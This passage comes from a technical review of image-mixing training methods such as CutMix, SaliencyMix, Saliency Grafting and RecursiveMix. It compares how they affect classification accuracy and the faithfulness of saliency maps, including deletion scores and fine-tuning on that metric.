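More than one of these explanations could be true, and the causes may differ between attribution methods. If the drop disappeared only when the new final layer used binary cross-entropy, the softmax loss would be the more likely cause. Ordinary training also uses that loss, so CutMix would only have made its effect worse.

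## Training methods meant to keep the accuracy and improve the maps

CutMix raised accuracy in both settings that Won and colleagues tested, and lowered the deletion score in both. They also tested three related methods, with one network per method and dataset:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet deletion score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.32% | 52.13 | 92.52% | 27.53 |
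| CutMix | 78.60% | 46.16 | 93.13% | 15.69 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.74% | 45.82 | 93.06% | 17.96 |
| RecursiveMix | 79.20% | 52.63 | 94.38% | 19.48 |
| PixMix | 77.40% | 48.85 | 92.86% | 24.26 |

Only RecursiveMix on ImageNet improves accuracy without lowering the deletion score. On CIFAR-10, every method lowers the score. PixMix, which keeps one-hot labels, lowers it least but raises accuracy by only a third of a point.

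### One-hot CutMix

Won and colleagues suggest mixing images but keeping one-hot labels when explanations matter as much as accuracy, as in medicine, where training data is also scarce. Yun and colleagues had already trained a network this way in 2019. This method, one-hot CutMix, splices two images as usual, then gives the result only the label of the image that fills the larger part.

One-hot CutMix had an error of 15.89% on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.47% for CutMix and 16.45% for the ordinary model. It therefore keeps a little over a quarter of CutMix's gain. One-hot CutMix is mostly Cutout with a piece of another photograph in the hole, because with the patch sizes that CutMix draws, the pasted patch covers more than half of the image only about 18% of the time. Cutout itself had an error of 16.53% on this network, so the piece of photograph helps.

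Softer labels seem to account for much of the rest of the accuracy gain. Label smoothing alone gave an error of 16.73% and Cutout alone was no better than ordinary training, but together they lowered the error to 15.61%. If hiding part of an image works best with a softer label, it will be hard to drop the soft label without losing accuracy.

One-hot labels also correct some errors and make others worse. A small strip of carpet from a cat photo no longer adds any weight to "cat". But if a patch covering 30% of the image hides the whole dog, CutMix gives "dog" a weight of 0.7 and one-hot CutMix gives it 1. If the patch shows a cat's face, the one-hot label trains the network to ignore a visible cat. OA-CutMix, by Nauen and colleagues, corrects the labels for the carpet and the hidden dog, but still mixes the labels when both animals are visible.

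Yun and colleagues did not test the one-hot network's maps. The closest evidence comes from the images-only version of Mixup, which kept 98% of the ordinary network's deletion score on ImageNet and 69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% and 57% for full CutMix. One-hot CutMix may well do better than full CutMix on this measure, but this is a guess based on a different way of mixing images.

A one-hot label is easier to justify when no second photograph is involved. In *$S^2$-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) cut eye-catching patches from an image, blend them with fractal patterns, enlarge them and mix them back into the same image, leaving the label unchanged. However, their full recipe also switches at random to Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix, so the network still trains on mixed labels. They test accuracy, robustness and calibration, but not whether the maps are faithful.

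### SaliencyMix

Another approach keeps the mixed labels but chooses better patches. Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020) designed *SaliencyMix* to stop mislabelled background patches from teaching a network the wrong cues. The method computes a saliency map of image B, which marks the places likely to catch a person's eye. It then finds the map's brightest pixel and cuts out a patch containing it, centred on it if possible. It pastes the patch at the same position in image A and mixes the labels by area, as CutMix does.

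The saliency map comes from a method first designed to detect people in a scene. The method uses neither class labels nor the classifier, so the map can't show what the classifier relies on. Uddin and colleagues also cut patches from the least salient place, and the error rose sharply.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with SaliencyMix had an error of 21.26%, compared with 21.40% for CutMix. On CIFAR-100, the gain over CutMix depends on what other augmentation is used. With a ResNet-18 and no other augmentation, the error fell from 34.42% to 28.73%, but with random cropping and flipping it fell only from 19.42% to 19.29%. These augmentations are standard, so the smaller gain is the one to expect in practice.

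Uddin and colleagues show a few class activation maps that fit the target object closely. Won and colleagues' measurements are less favourable. The deletion score of Uddin and colleagues' method on ImageNet is slightly below CutMix's. Its average energy score is also lower, at 0.476 compared with 0.500, but guided backpropagation accounts for the difference. Without it, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.505 and 0.504.

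SaliencyMix avoids most patches of mislabelled background, so it should have scored higher on ImageNet if such patches caused most of CutMix's drop there. Its result is some evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the most eye-catching spot is not always on the labelled object and a patch can still hide the object in image A. On CIFAR-10, SaliencyMix did recover 2.3 points, mainly with Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck attribution.

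### Saliency Grafting

Park, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Grafting*, objected that SaliencyMix teaches the network to depend on the most striking part of an object by always showing that part. Their method computes its map from the network being trained, by summing the absolute feature values at each position in the last convolutional layer. It then applies a softmax, marks the positions that are above average, keeps a random selection of them, and pastes the corresponding pieces of B into A.

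The labels depend on saliency instead of area. For each image, the method computes how much of its saliency is still visible:

$$I = \frac{\lVert S \odot M \rVert_2}{\lVert S \rVert_2}$$

where $S$ is the image's saliency map, $M$ marks its visible places, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Each class's label weight is its own $I$ divided by the sum of the two.

For example, a cat photograph and a dog photograph might each have four equal regions, with saliencies of 4, 3, 0 and 0 for the cat and 3, 4, 0 and 0 for the dog. The method pastes the cat's first region over the dog's. The only salient region still visible from each photograph has saliency 4, so each has a visible share of 4/√(4² + 3²) = 0.8. The label is half cat and half dog, whereas CutMix, which weights labels by area, would make it a quarter cat.

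On CIFAR-100, with the large network that Yun and colleagues used, the method's error was 13.94%, compared with 14.47% for CutMix and 14.74% for SaliencyMix. Most of the benefit came from choosing regions at random instead of always taking the most salient ones, which lowered the error from 14.63% to 14.14% with area labels. Switching to saliency labels lowered it by another 0.2 points.

Park and colleagues also removed the most salient quarter of each test image in TinyImageNet. The error rose by 17 points for networks trained with Saliency Grafting, 19 with SaliencyMix and 30 with PuzzleMix. This suggests that Saliency Grafting spreads a network's reliance over more regions, which could by itself lower a deletion score even if the maps stayed faithful.

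The Saliency Grafting paper measures localisation on the bird photographs, using class activation maps and the 15% cut-off, but does not run a deletion test on the maps. Saliency Grafting reached 38.58%, compared with 29.09% for ordinary training and 27.95% for CutMix. Better classification may explain part of the gain. All these figures are lower than those of Yun and colleagues because the networks started without ImageNet training.

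### Training on maps that may be wrong

Saliency Grafting can reinforce errors in its own maps, a problem SaliencyMix avoids. If a map highlights the rails in a photograph of a locomotive, the method pastes pieces of rail into other photographs with a large label weight for "locomotive". The network learns to associate rails with locomotives, and the next map highlights the rails more strongly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the quality of the map, and they train for five passes without mixing to make the first maps less noisy.

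Covering the bright region instead of pasting it would have the opposite effect. Xu, Kao and Keuper (2025) do this in *Informed Mixing* with GradMix, which they designed to help networks detect objects from unknown classes. It computes a Layer-CAM map of the network during training and pastes a shrunken second image over the most activated area. If the network relies on the rails and the map correctly highlights them, the network has to find something else to use, such as the engine. But if the map wrongly highlights the engine, GradMix keeps hiding the engine and leaves the rails visible.

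Xu and colleagues show example maps that cover broader areas after this training. Those maps can't show whether the method worked as intended, because they come from the same kind of tool that guided the training. A better check would be to cover the engine and the rails separately in the image to see how each affects the prediction.

### RecursiveMix

RecursiveMix reuses the mixed images from the previous training step. As *Survey* (2021), a review of image mixing and deleting, describes it, the method shrinks an earlier mixed image and pastes it into a new one. The pasted piece may already contain several classes, and the label gives each class weight in proportion to its area. Training also has a second objective:

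$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \omega\lambda\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{roi}}, p^h)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the mixed image. $p^h$ is the network's prediction for the earlier image at full size, and $p_{\text{roi}}$ is its prediction from the features in the region containing the shrunken copy. KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. The weight $\lambda$ is the mixing ratio, and Won and colleagues set the constant $\omega$ to 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The network therefore has to recognise the same content at two sizes and in different surroundings.

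On ImageNet, RecursiveMix's half-point lead over the ordinary network in deletion score is not significant (p = 0.227). The score fell from 57.55 to 55.71 for Grad-CAM but rose by almost 2 points each for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

The lack of a drop with RecursiveMix suggests that mixed labels don't always harm maps. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the pasted image covers a random share of the new image, up to half, so the new image gets 75% of the label on average. If the ImageNet network used the same range, its labels were at least as soft as those of labels-only Mixup, which scored 45.66. The difference may be that RecursiveMix's labels describe what is in the picture, so the network can still be confident about a photograph of one object.

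Two other features of RecursiveMix could have helped. It pastes a whole shrunken image, as ResizeMix does, so the patch is less likely to leave out the labelled object. Its second objective also rewards the network for basing a prediction on features from the right region, as class activation maps assume it does. Nobody has separated these effects, and training RecursiveMix with $\omega$ set to zero would be a simple way to start.

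The CIFAR-10 result is a reason for caution, because the deletion score there was still 29% below the ordinary network's.

### Fine-tuning on the deletion score

Won and colleagues also tried to repair networks after training. They took the CIFAR-10 networks already trained with Mixup and CutMix, and trained them for ten more passes with an added objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = f\!\left(x_{\text{least}}^{i}\right) - f\!\left(x_{\text{random}}^{i}\right)$$

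This is the gap at deletion step $i$, and the deletion score is the sum of these gaps. Won and colleagues call it a loss, but training has to increase it because a larger gap means a better score. The maps came from Grad-CAM.

| Attribution method | CutMix | CutMix after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.32 | 19.39 |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | 9.47 | 14.52 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.89 | 20.76 |
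| Integrated Gradients | 21.02 | 23.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 14.73 | 17.14 |
| Average | 15.69 | 19.14 |

The average recovered 29% of the distance to the ordinary network's 27.53. Mixup improved more, from 12.15 to 18.27.

The test measures the same quantity that the training increased, and that quantity can rise without the map improving. For example, a network's average output might be 0.60 when the map guides the deletion and 0.35 when the order is random, a gap of 0.25. If fine-tuning made the network more sensitive to scattered grey squares, the random-order output might fall to 0.25. The gap would grow to 0.35, even though the map was the same and the network had become less robust. Greater confidence could also widen the gap. Won and colleagues don't report the two outputs separately for the fine-tuned networks, or those networks' accuracy. They also don't report results for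 a network given ten more passes without the new objective.

They take the gains for the other four attribution methods as a sign of a general improvement. A change in confidence could also raise all five scores, but it should raise them in roughly equal proportion. The score rose by 35% for Grad-CAM and 53% for information-bottleneck attribution, but by only 10% to 16% for the three pixel methods. Grad-CAM and information-bottleneck attribution had also lost the most after CutMix, so some of the improvement may be real.

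This kind of training could even make an inaccurate map accurate by changing the network to match it. If Grad-CAM highlights the engine while the network relies on the rails, the network can raise its score by starting to rely on the engine. To find out whether this happened, one would have to score the fine-tuned networks with a test not used in training, such as the rank correlation used by Hesse and colleagues.

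### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied how training could make the gradient maps of ordinary networks less noisy. They used adversarial training, which finds the tiny change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image. This trains the network to give the same answer for all nearby images, which should make its gradients less erratic.

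To this they added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network:

$$A' = A + \text{Conv}_{1\times 1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map in $A$, and the $1 \times 1$ convolution recombines the blurred maps at each location. Adding the original $A$ preserves the detail. The reasoning comes from a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, in which the gradient map can differ between two images by at most

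$$\sup|H''| \;\lVert w\rVert^2 \;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

A function that curves less therefore has a steadier map. Blurring the features should also reduce the curvature of a deep network, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

Bhusal and colleagues compared three networks on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three classified correctly. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

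| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8% | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6% |
| Sparsity, plain gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Output instability, plain gradient | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 |
| Faithfulness, plain gradient | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Faithfulness, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

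Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map's heat. Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. Adversarial training raised it, and smoothing reversed most of the increase on ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10. Both steps made the maps more stable under random noise in the image.

The faithfulness score measures how fast accuracy drops as the pixels that the map ranks highest are removed. It rose in most cases, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it fell from 0.32 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. The scores are not corrected for the effect of deleting random pixels, so a more fragile network would score higher.

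In one study, 65 graduate students rated the smoothed networks' maps highest. On a five-point scale for whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision, these maps scored 3.33 and the ordinary maps 2.08. Some students praised the smoothed networks' maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

Bhusal and colleagues did not apply the method to networks trained with CutMix. The method lowered accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 30 on ImageNette, which would far outweigh the roughly 2 points that CutMix adds on ImageNet. Gairola and colleagues retrained only the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which lowered accuracy far less, but the deletion results were mixed.
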